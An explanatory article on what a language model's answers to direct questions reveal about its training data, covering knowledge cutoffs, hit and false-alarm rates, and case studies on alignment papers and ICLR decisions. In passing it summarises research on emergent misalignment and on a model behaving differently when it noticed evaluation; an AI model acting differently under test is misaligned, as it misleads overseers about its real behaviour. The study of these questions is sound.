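# Asking a language model about a document: what its answers show about what it learned in training

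## What a direct question about a document tests

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets this ability, and most of its factual knowledge, from training on a vast collection of documents, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. People often want to know whether a particular document was in that collection. A novelist may suspect that a company used her book. A researcher who tests a model on published exam questions needs to know whether the answers were in its training data. The obvious approach is to ask the model about the document. For a paper, someone might ask whether it knows the paper, who wrote it, what it found and what the third table shows.

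A *direct question* is a plainly worded question about a document, asked without giving the model the document or a search tool. It is easy to ask, but the answer is harder to interpret, because a model can answer correctly without having processed the document in training and can also answer incorrectly after processing it.

### How pretraining stores information

Developers train a model in stages, the first and largest of which is *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable in that context. This process repeats many times with new stretches of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for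 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens.

The finished model has no stored copy of its training documents to search. When it answers from memory, it computes the answer from its weights, which Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) call implicit knowledge retrieval in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*. What the model retains of a document therefore depends on how much the document changed the weights, and that depends a good deal on repetition. For example, an invented paper, *Sleep Loss and Medication Errors in Night-Shift Nurses*, has 412 participants. That number may appear nowhere else, while the main conclusion recurs in the abstract, the press release and later papers that cite the study, and each of these texts pushes the weights in the same direction. A model may therefore know roughly what a paper found but none of its figures.

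*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that models can memorize only a limited amount of their training text, and that the limit depends on the number of weights. Past that limit, they memorize less of each text and rely more on general patterns. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that the model forgot some while it learned others. Research reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the incoming text triggers associated information. Researchers have located and edited individual facts there, but they have no method for recovering a list of the training documents from the weights.

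After pretraining, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, also shapes when the model answers and when it declines.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. In principle, this makes it easy to find documents the model cannot have learned, but the date is not exact.

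A model can have two cutoff dates. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", separately from the training data cutoff. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but the training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A paper from April 2025 could therefore be in the data, but few people would have written about it by July. OpenAI's web crawler collected pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, and OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for any of the data.

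*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a published cutoff does not guarantee that a model has learned nothing newer. Companies publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and later training stages can add some newer information. The release date is a safer limit, since most providers do not change a version's weights after release.

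Asking a model for its cutoff helps little. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) questioned models about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date after which correct answers became less frequent. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, matching xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. Several models showed two drops, possibly because the developer added newer material in a separate, less extensive round of training. A document can therefore predate the cutoff and still fall in a period that the model covers poorly.

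### Why outsiders question the model

Searching the training data would be the better test. A few research groups publish their data in full, so anyone can search it, but most developers do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep their training data private.

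Two recent laws require some disclosure of training data, but not in enough detail to identify a document. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required a "high-level summary of the datasets". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of a few general paragraphs and names no datasets.

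The European Union's AI Act requires more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, though small firms can list fewer. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, reviewed the summaries it could find. Its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition they had used, so nobody could look up the pages in it. Even a complete list of domains would show only which sites a crawler had visited, not which papers it had collected from a site that might hold a million.

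Some statistical tests of what a model learned in training use the probabilities it assigns to each word of a document, but many commercial services hide those probabilities. Anyone who can send the model text can still ask it about the document directly.

### What can lie behind a right answer

Suppose someone asks a model what the nurse paper found, and it correctly replies that nurses who slept less made more errors. The paper itself may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned the finding from other texts about the paper, such as a review article, a discussion thread or text written by another model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so whatever an older model had learned about a paper could in principle reach the newer one even if the paper was not in the newer model's training data.

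The model may also have inferred the answer. The title nearly states the finding, and anyone who knows that tired people make mistakes would guess it. The model can also guess names if one laboratory dominates a small field.

The model may also have found the answer in a web search or in its operator's instructions, in which case the answer is not evidence about training. Chat products may search the web without being asked, and their operators place instructions ahead of the conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite reported instructions to Claude that included the news that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, after that model's cutoff. A questioner can rule this out by querying the model through its API, with tools off and no added instructions. The remaining causes are much harder to separate.

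The difference between training on a document and training on other text about it matters more to some people than to others. A novelist with a copyright claim wants to know whether the book itself was in the training data. For a researcher testing a model on exam questions, an answer key posted on a forum would compromise the results as much as the exam itself.

### What can lie behind a wrong answer or "I don't know"

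If the model instead gives a false finding, or replies that it does not know the paper, the paper may have been absent from training. It may also have been present but weakly stored, because the model processed it only once among trillions of tokens and training on later text gradually erased what little it had learned.

Recall can also fail when storage did not. Researchers call the information that a model's weights hold, whether or not a given question brings it out, *latent knowledge*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares the situation, cautiously, with having a word on the tip of one's tongue. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes models that went through further training on a specialist subject and afterwards could still pick correct answers from a list, though they had become worse at producing answers themselves. Direction matters too: among the experiments that *The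 Future of Facts* (2026) reviews are some in which training a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". A model might name the author of a given paper and fail to name the paper when given the author. (In AI safety, "eliciting latent knowledge" also names a different problem, that of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows.)

Finally, post-training may have made the model cautious. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have known the date all along and been trained to deny it. But as Paleka and colleagues concede, newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so it could have guessed the day. Small changes to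 a prompt can also have the opposite effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) traces refusals by Meta's Llama models to the date in the prompt, which in their standard format appears directly under a line stating the cutoff.

Because of this behaviour, Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately from wrong answers. Anthropic (2026) similarly marks each answer in the factual tests on its Transparency Hub as right, wrong or declined.

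### Five kinds of question

A model can guess the answers to some questions about a document more easily than others. The table starts with the easiest to guess and uses the nurse paper as its example.

| Kind of question | Example | How the answer could come out right without the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of recognition: the model's own statement that it knows the document, before anyone checks any content | Do you know this paper? | The model says yes to any plausible title |
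| Bibliographic facts: title, authors, year, journal | Who wrote it, and when? | Catalogues and reference lists repeat these facts; a prominent name in the field is a fair guess |
| Gist: the topic and main conclusion | What did it find? | The title hints at it; summaries repeat it |
| Specific detail: a number, a choice of method, a minor result | How many nurses took part? | A lucky guess, or another text that gives the figure |
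| Verbatim recall: the document's own wording | How does the second paragraph go? | Another text quotes the passage |

The order is rough, because a descriptive title can make the gist easier to guess than the authors' names. The number of participants in a study also has only so many plausible values, and round numbers are especially likely. Pęzik and colleagues had the same problem with their news questions and removed those that could be answered without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

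Exact wording is hard to guess because the probabilities for each word multiply. If a fluent model had a one in three chance of guessing each next word of an unfamiliar passage (an invented and generous figure), it would get twenty words in a row right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. But exact wording is also usually hard to remember. Models don't learn most documents well enough to recite them, so a failure to recite is poor evidence that a document was absent from the training data.

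### Hits, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

Asking about documents that the model is known to have learned is a *positive control*. The *hit rate* is the share of these documents for which the model claims recognition or answers correctly, depending on the question. Asking about documents that the model cannot have learned is a *negative control*. A claim of recognition or an apparently right answer there is a *false alarm*, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of these documents that produce one. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the answer is if the model learned the document than if it did not.

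The ratio tells the questioner how far to move from the *prior*, the probability they gave to the document's having been in training before they asked. The rule is easiest in odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model, asked whether it recognizes a paper, answers yes for 60% of the papers it was trained on and 20% of the papers it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a yes triples the odds that the paper was in training. If the questioner thought the odds were even, they are now 3 to 1, or 75%. If the paper is obscure and the prior was only 5%, or 1 to 19, the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 such obscure papers, the model was trained on 50 and answers yes for 30 of them, but it also answers yes for 190 of the other 950, so most of its yes answers are false alarms.

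The model denies knowing 40% of the papers it learned and 80% of the others, so a denial halves the odds that it learned the paper. A probability of 50% before the question falls to 33%.

Suppose the questioner asks for a verbatim passage instead, and the model succeeds with 10% of the papers it learned and 0.1% of those it did not. A success multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the 5% prior to 84%, while a failure lowers the 50% prior only to 47%. The ratios from several questions about the same paper can't simply be multiplied together. A model that learned the authors' names from a review article may well have learned the main finding from it too, so multiplying the two ratios would count that article twice.

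All of this assumes that the questioner knows the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and good controls for measuring them are hard to find. Papers published after a model's release are convenient negative controls, but the model may decline to answer any question that includes a recent date. Its false alarm rate for those papers will then be lower than for older papers that were not in its training data. The training data also contained no reviews or press reports of the newer papers, so these controls measure guessing but can't show whether a right answer about an older paper came from the paper itself or from texts about it. Positive controls are even harder to find when the training data are secret. The questioner has to use documents so widely copied that any large web collection would include them, such as the US Constitution, and the hit rate for these is a poor guide to the hit rate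 for a rarely cited conference paper.

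## Checking four alignment papers for memorization

In August 2026 a researcher tested whether language models can plan experiments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The researcher removed most of the experiments from four published papers and counted how many each of seven models could propose. A model that had learned a paper in training could recall the missing experiments instead of thinking of them, so the researcher checked for memorization by asking the models about the papers. One model answered that it recognized a paper that did not exist when its training ended.

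### The masked papers

All four papers date from 2026:

- Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on text that differed only in its material about AI systems, to see whether reading about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave.
- Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, followed up a 2025 discovery called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.
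- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their Model Spec, a statement of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training.
- *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice that someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation.

Claude Opus 4.8 split each paper into separate claims, kept the main one and deleted the others, along with any mention of them in the abstract, introduction and appendix. For the main claim of *Conditional misalignment*, for example, Dubiński and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime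 industry. The models under test could read about this result and had to propose what else the team had done.

Each proposal had to state what the experiment would change, what it would measure and what the result would establish. Each model had four attempts and could make up to 64 proposals in each. Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched one of the removed experiments. A model's score was the average number of removed experiments it found.

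### Asking whether a model recognizes the paper

To detect memorization, the researcher showed each model the masked paper and asked whether it recognized the paper from training and whether it recalled any of the removed experiments. If it did either, the researcher excluded its score for that paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed this check on *Alignment Pretraining*, the only failures among the 28 combinations of model and paper. The larger Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, passed on all four papers, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano. The researcher found it odd that only weaker models had failed and suspected that the larger ones remembered *Alignment Pretraining* too.

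The model had part of the paper in front of it, so this was not quite a direct question, and recall is hard to tell from guessing. A model that claims to remember a removed experiment may have inferred what it probably was, as it had to do in the main task. Models can do this well without any memory of the paper. Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 7.0 of the 12 experiments removed from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared four months after Sonnet's release. The researcher later explained that the check had relied on the models' own reports.

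### Which models could have learned the paper

Another alignment researcher objected that Haiku 4.5 came out before *Alignment Pretraining* and so could not have memorized it. The study and the discussion beneath it gave conflicting dates for both the paper and the models. *Alignment Pretraining* has two dates because it appeared as a summary on 21 December 2025 and as a full paper in January 2026. Tice and Radmard signed the summary (Cam, Puria and colleagues, 2025) with their first names only.

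Haiku is older than both. Anthropic released it on 15 October 2025, according to the company's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. Its identifier contains the date 1 October 2025, and versions dated this way do not change, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*. A leaked draft can't explain Haiku's answer either, because Tice and colleagues wrote their test questions with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after Haiku 4.5. Haiku's claim of recognition was therefore a false alarm. Haiku may have known the idea behind the paper, since Tice and colleagues credit the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" to earlier work from 2025.

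The critic made the same argument about Sonnet 4.6, giving its cutoff as May 2025, but Anthropic's own pages disagree about that model:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of its public internet data.
- A help page from Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of its training data.
- Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives August 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and January 2026 as the training data cutoff.

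The dates don't establish whether Sonnet was trained on the December summary or the full paper. The May date covers only public internet data, and Anthropic also trained Sonnet on data from other companies, contractors, users and its own staff and systems, some of which may be newer. If the January date is right, the training data could have included the summary and possibly the full paper.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had a better chance of learning the paper. Anthropic gives January 2026 as both cutoffs for Opus 4.8, and its *Claude Fable 5* gives the same month for Fable.

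| Model | Released | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Flagged on *Alignment Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | August 2025 | January 2026 (other pages give earlier dates) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | No |

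The one Claude model that certainly had not learned the paper claimed to know it, while the two with the most recent data made no such claim. The researcher accepted the correction and suggested that older, weaker models might be more prone to inventing memories. That is plausible, but one false claim is little evidence for it. The larger models may also have been cautious. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Opus 4.8 improved in one evaluation mainly by abstaining when it was uncertain, so the fact that it didn't claim to recognize the paper is only weak evidence that it had not learned it.

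The other three papers appeared between April and June 2026, after the training data of all four Claude models ended, so they happened to serve as negative controls. No Claude model claimed to recognize any of them. Adding Haiku's answer on *Alignment Pretraining* gives one false alarm in 13 chances. But the researcher did not run the check on any paper the models were known to have learned, so the check's hit rate and the likelihood ratio of a yes are unknown.

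### Whether the flagged models scored higher

If Haiku and Sonnet remembered the experiments removed from *Alignment Pretraining*, they should have found more of them than the other models did. With 64 proposals, Sonnet found an average of 5.2 of the nine experiments and Haiku found 3.2. The averages for the five models that passed the check ranged from 2.8 for GPT-5.4-nano to 5.0 for GPT-5.5. Haiku was near the bottom of that range, and Sonnet was 0.2 above the top, a difference far too small to be meaningful with four attempts per model.

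Sonnet also did well on the three papers that appeared after its release, which it could not have learned in training. It beat Fable on them by 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5 experiments. The average, 0.7, equals its lead on *Alignment Pretraining*. If Sonnet had memorized *Alignment Pretraining* and Fable had not, its lead there should have been larger.

These scores suggest that neither flagged model remembered most of the experiments, but they can't rule out that one remembered a little. A model could know the paper's main finding and none of the follow-up experiments, which would not raise its score because the main finding was already in the text it was given. Fable may also have learned something about the paper, which would have narrowed Sonnet's lead. The researcher didn't measure how much memory helps with this task, but could have done so by masking the 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which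 several of the models evidently knew.

It would also help to look at which experiments the flagged models found. The five models that passed the check found seven of the nine between them. If Haiku or Sonnet had proposed one of the other two, that would be better evidence of memory than a high total of experiments that other models could guess.

### Asking for the authors' names

After the objection, the researcher instead gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to guess the authors' surnames. Each model had four attempts per paper, and its best one counted.

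| Model | *Alignment Pretraining* | *Conditional misalignment* | *Model Spec Midtraining* | *Prefill Awareness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
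| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No model named any author of *Alignment Pretraining*, and the researcher and the critic agreed that memorization did not explain the study's results. The failure to name an author fits the dates for Haiku but is weaker evidence for Sonnet, because a model can know what a paper found without knowing who wrote it.

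The highest scores were for *Conditional misalignment*, which at least two of the three high scorers could not have learned in training. It appeared in April 2026, three months after the training data of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ended. Those two models and GPT-5.5 all named Betley, Sztyber-Betley, Tan and Evans, who had worked on the 2025 paper about emergent misalignment, but missed the first author, Jan Dubiński, who was new to the team. The subtitle contains "emergent misalignment", so a model that has learned who discovered the effect can name most of the authors from the title.

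The models' proposals also gave no sign that they knew the paper. Five of the seven experiments removed from it concern inoculation prompting, a main topic of its abstract. In this technique, developers add an instruction to harmful training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, hoping that the model won't misbehave elsewhere. No model proposed any of the five experiments, even with 64 proposals per attempt, although Opus, Fable and GPT-5.5 could name 80% of the paper's authors. When the researcher revealed one of the five, these three models proposed another closely related experiment in only about a quarter of attempts.

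Common surnames caused the low scores on the other two papers. Six of the seven models named Li for *Model Spec Midtraining*, and none named Wichers, Price, Marks or Kutasov. Three named Wang for *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Counting the best of four attempts made such matches more likely. If a model included Li in a third of its guesses for any AI paper, it would do so at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time. A rarer surname would be better evidence of memorization, but no model named Africa, the surname of an author on both *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* and *Alignment Pretraining*.

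The questioner could correct for common surnames by checking how often a model gives the same names for unrelated papers. This check would not help with *Conditional misalignment*, where the models drew on real knowledge of an earlier paper by almost the same team.

### Using an older model to measure guessing

The critic preferred to ask about a paper's content. In his own work, he gave a model the title and authors and asked it to recall as many details as possible. He suggested making the same request of a model whose knowledge cutoff predates the paper. That model can't remember the paper, so its score shows how much a model can guess from the title, the authors' names and general knowledge of the field.

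One of the papers is *Alignment Pretraining: AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*. A model trained before the paper came out could correctly infer from this title that the team varied how much text about AI its models learned from, that stories of misbehaving AI made the models worse, and that stories of well-behaved AI made them better. It would be much less likely to guess that the team's filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data as related to AI, or that documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

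A result that contradicts the paper's title is especially useful. Tice and colleagues gave one model extra documents about misaligned AI. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions less often than a model that had received no extra documents, which is the opposite of what someone would guess from the title.

The older model may also be worse at guessing, which would make the newer one appear to remember more than it does. In the author-name check for *Conditional misalignment*, Haiku named none of the authors and Fable named four. Neither model could have learned the paper, and Fable did better because it knew more about the field. If Haiku had been the baseline, Fable's lead would have looked like memory of the paper.

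One way to correct for any advantage the newer model has in guessing is to ask both models about another paper, published too recently for either to have trained on it. Suppose the newer model gets 10 percentage points more of the details right than the older model on that paper, and 30 points more on the paper in question. Better guessing could then account for about 10 of the 30 points. The other 20 would suggest that the newer model had learned something about the paper, though possibly from a summary or a discussion of it. The older model also has to answer even when unsure, or the baseline will be too low.

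### Papers that a model did seem to remember

The critic asked Fable 5 about the papers' content through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, to avoid any personal settings in his chat account. Fable gave some reasonable answers about *Alignment Pretraining*, but to him they all read like guesses. It recalled much more of his own paper on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. For example, it recalled that a model his team had trained for the study wrote type hints during evaluations but not in normal use, which would be very hard to guess from a title. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable or function should hold.

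The comparison makes Fable's vagueness about *Alignment Pretraining* more informative, because it shows that Fable can recall a specific detail of an alignment paper and will state it. A document known to be in the training data would be a stronger positive control, since the main evidence that Fable learned the critic's paper is its correct answer. His paper may also have been discussed more online, which would make it easier to recall.

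In a separate online discussion of Fable 5, another researcher described asking it about their own 2024 paper, which had only 11 citations. The model gave nearly all the technical details and could paraphrase large parts of the paper sentence by sentence. With so few citations, there were probably few other texts that covered the paper in such detail, so the model most likely learned them from the paper itself.

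Someone asked how the researcher knew that the model had not looked the paper up. The researcher had told it not to search, and the chat app, which normally shows when Claude searches the web, showed no search. But the answer was so good that the researcher still put the chance of a hidden search tool at about 10%. As a negative control, the researcher could ask the same model, in the same app, about an equally obscure paper published the week before. A detailed and accurate answer would show that the model had access to outside information, while a failure would make a hidden search tool less likely.

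We can't estimate a hit rate from anecdotes like these, because people are more likely to post when a model can describe their obscure paper than when it can't, and nobody counted how many authors had tried this.

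## GPT-5.5 asked whether it remembers conference decisions

The check on the four alignment papers relied on models' reports about their own memory, and nobody knew how often such reports were right. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) collected similar reports on 400 papers and varied the wording of the question. They had trained models to predict, from a machine-learning paper alone, whether a conference accepted it, and compared these with commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's training data extended past the dates of many of the decisions, so the model might have remembered some of them instead of judging the papers.

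Half of the 400 papers came from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its submissions, reviews and decisions, including rejections, on the website OpenReview. The other half came from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers. Many conferences don't publish the papers they reject, so Konan and colleagues counted an arXiv paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings. For many of these papers, there may have been no public decision for GPT-5.5 to learn.

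### Five wordings

Each half contained 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers. Konan and colleagues tried five wordings on every paper:

- **Title:** the title alone, with a question about whether the model remembered the decision.
- **Title and abstract:** the same question with the abstract added.
- **Multiple choice:** the title and abstract, with "accept", "reject" and a third option to choose from.
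- **Continuation:** the first sentence after the abstract, with a question about whether the model recognized the paper.
- **Search framing:** a question phrased as if the model could look up the conference and the outcome.

The table shows how often GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decision.

| Wording | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | arXiv 2024 | arXiv 2025 | arXiv 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 7% | 44% | 17% | 23% |
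| Title and abstract | 22% | 4% | 46% | 13% | 10% |
| Multiple choice | 33% | 0% | 73% | 16% | 0% |
| Continuation | 52% | 25% | 60% | 39% | 43% |
| Search framing | 44% | 25% | 52% | 42% | 13% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 December 2025. The ICLR 2025 decisions came out before that date and the 2026 decisions after it, so the 2026 decisions are a negative control. The model claimed to remember more decisions from 2025 than from 2026 under every wording of the question.

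The arXiv papers don't fully fit Konan and colleagues' claim that recognition follows the cutoff exactly. Given only the title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember a larger share of the decisions from 2026 than of those from 2025. However, the 2026 share, 23%, was only seven of 30 papers. The years are also imprecise, because accepted papers are dated by the conference and rejected ones by an upload.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff is January 2025, claimed to remember decisions far less often. Konan and colleagues tried the same wordings on it with 50 papers from each source. Eighty of the 100 papers belonged to groups dated after its cutoff, and it claimed to remember a decision in only one of 400 answers about them. GPT-5.5 did so in about 66 of 535 answers about ICLR 2026 papers, or 12%. Wording also affected Gemini's answers. Of the 20 arXiv papers from 2024, it claimed to remember a decision for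 one when asked by title and for six in the multiple-choice version.

### What a yes is worth under each wording

Dividing the claim rate for ICLR 2025 by the rate for ICLR 2026 gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 for the title question, 2.1 for the continuation question and 1.8 for the search framing. The model and the papers are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the wording. If someone doesn't know which of the two years a paper is from and thinks them equally likely, a yes to the title question raises the probability that the decision predates the cutoff from 50% to 81%. A yes to the continuation question raises it to 68%, and a yes to the search framing raises it to 64%.

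Multiple choice separated the years best. It produced no false alarms on 107 papers. If its underlying false alarm rate were above about 3%, it would probably have produced at least one, so its ratio is likely to be 11 or more. The other ratios are also rough. For example, the title question produced only about eight false alarms, so its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8.

The continuation question may have drawn more claims because it is about the paper, and recognizing a paper is easier than remembering its decision. The search framing implies that an answer is available, which may encourage the model to give one. Multiple choice may have made it easy to decline. These are guesses, since Konan and colleagues don't print the questions or say what the third option was.

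The ratios also compare decisions from two years, which only approximates comparing decisions the model learned with decisions it didn't. Nobody knows how many of the 2025 decisions GPT-5.5 learned. If it learned half of them and falsely claimed to remember 7% of the rest, it must have claimed to remember 53% of those it learned, and the ratio for the title question would be 7.6.

Asking several times and counting a single yes as a yes doesn't help. GPT-5.5 said yes at least once for 80% of the ICLR 2025 papers and 44% of the ICLR 2026 papers, a ratio of 1.8.

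Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that the setting of the question can matter even more. When he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only the titles of 39 ICLR 2026 papers, it recognized none that he could count as remembered. When it reviewed the same papers, it said in 11 reviews that it recognized the paper. It also claimed to recognize 19 of 284 submissions to ICLR 2027, all of which first appeared on arXiv at least three months after the model's release.

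### When the 2026 papers became public

The 2026 papers were submitted before GPT-5.5's cutoff, but the decisions came after it. According to ICLR's author guide, authors had to upload their papers to OpenReview by 24 September 2025 and could post them on arXiv during the review. The reviews became public on 11 November, and the decisions were due on 22 January 2026. In late November, someone exploited a fault in OpenReview and circulated the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, but ICLR's account of the incident shows that it had not yet made its decisions.

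GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned a 2026 paper, and even its reviews, without learning the decision. A claim to remember the decision would be a false alarm, but some of the 25% for the continuation question may be genuine recognition of the paper. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones, uses a stricter control for ICLR 2026 papers by limiting the comparison to models with documented cutoffs before September 2025.

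GPT-5.5 could still have seen a few 2026 decisions in later training, but its answers show no sign of this. When it claimed to remember a 2026 decision, it was correct about half the time: roughly 4 of 8 with the title, and 13 of 27 with both the continuation and the search framing.

Using invented titles avoids the problem of dates. Guo mixed 20 of them with 60 real titles from ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of the real papers and none of the invented ones. It named the correct first author for 27 of the 28, so most of its claims were probably genuine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized none of the 60, which could reflect ignorance or caution.

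### Response bias and balanced accuracy

When GPT-5.5 claimed to remember a 2025 ICLR decision from the title, it was right 79% of the time. Response bias, a tendency to favour one answer, can produce many right answers without memory, and the model answered "accept" for 65% of all the ICLR papers it claimed to remember.

Suppose a model answers that it remembers 100 papers, 80 of which were accepted, and answers "accept" for a random 65% of the 100. On average, it will be correct for 52 of the accepted papers and 7 of the rejected ones, or 59% overall, without remembering any of the decisions.

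*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this. It is the average of the model's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. In the example these are 65% and 35%, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. A model that always says "reject" also gets 50%, though its ordinary accuracy can be much higher because most conferences reject more papers than they accept. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355 papers and rejecting 8,408 that year, so always saying "reject" would have been right 61% of the time.

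GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy for the ICLR decisions it claimed to remember was 44%, no better than chance. Konan and colleagues conclude that it recognized many papers but didn't retrieve their decisions.

GPT-5.5 might still remember some decisions despite that average. If the 44% pools all five wordings, about 60% of the claims behind it came from the continuation and search questions, where GPT-5.5 was right only about half the time. The 79% for titles might include a few remembered decisions, or it might arise because accepted papers are better known, so the model claims to remember more of them and then answers "accept". A separate balanced accuracy for each wording and year would help distinguish these explanations.

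The 44% is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Across the five wordings, GPT-5.5 correctly gave about 58% of the ICLR decisions it claimed to remember. Ordinary accuracy can be that much higher than 44% only if most of those papers were accepted. Here the share would have to be about 85%, which is surprisingly high when half the papers in the sample were rejected. Konan and colleagues may have counted some unclear answers as wrong.

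### Whether GPT-5.5 judged recognized papers better

Konan and colleagues also used a test that doesn't depend on the decisions GPT-5.5 claimed to remember. If memory helped the model in the main experiment, where it read each paper and predicted the decision, it should have done better on papers it recognized.

| Papers | Recognized under at least one wording | Never recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 58% correct (121 papers) | 65% correct (78 papers) |
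| arXiv | 67% correct (142 papers) | 66% correct (57 papers) |

They checked these differences with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "recognized" and "not recognized" among the papers and counts how often chance produces a gap at least as large. This happened in 28% of the shuffles for ICLR and 88% for arXiv, so neither difference is good evidence of an effect. Accuracy also wasn't higher for papers that GPT-5.5 recognized under more wordings.

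GPT-5.5 predicted better on papers whose decisions it had "remembered" correctly, but Konan and colleagues rightly give this no weight. A model that rates a paper highly may say "accept" both when asked to recall the decision and when asked to predict it. If the paper was accepted, both answers will be right.

The test makes a large benefit from memory unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. With so few papers, a true advantage of about 7 percentage points on ICLR or 15 on arXiv is compatible with the results. The recognized ICLR group also included 47 papers from 2026, whose decisions GPT-5.5 could not have learned. Splitting the 2025 papers by their multiple-choice answers would have been a more direct test, though it would have used fewer papers.

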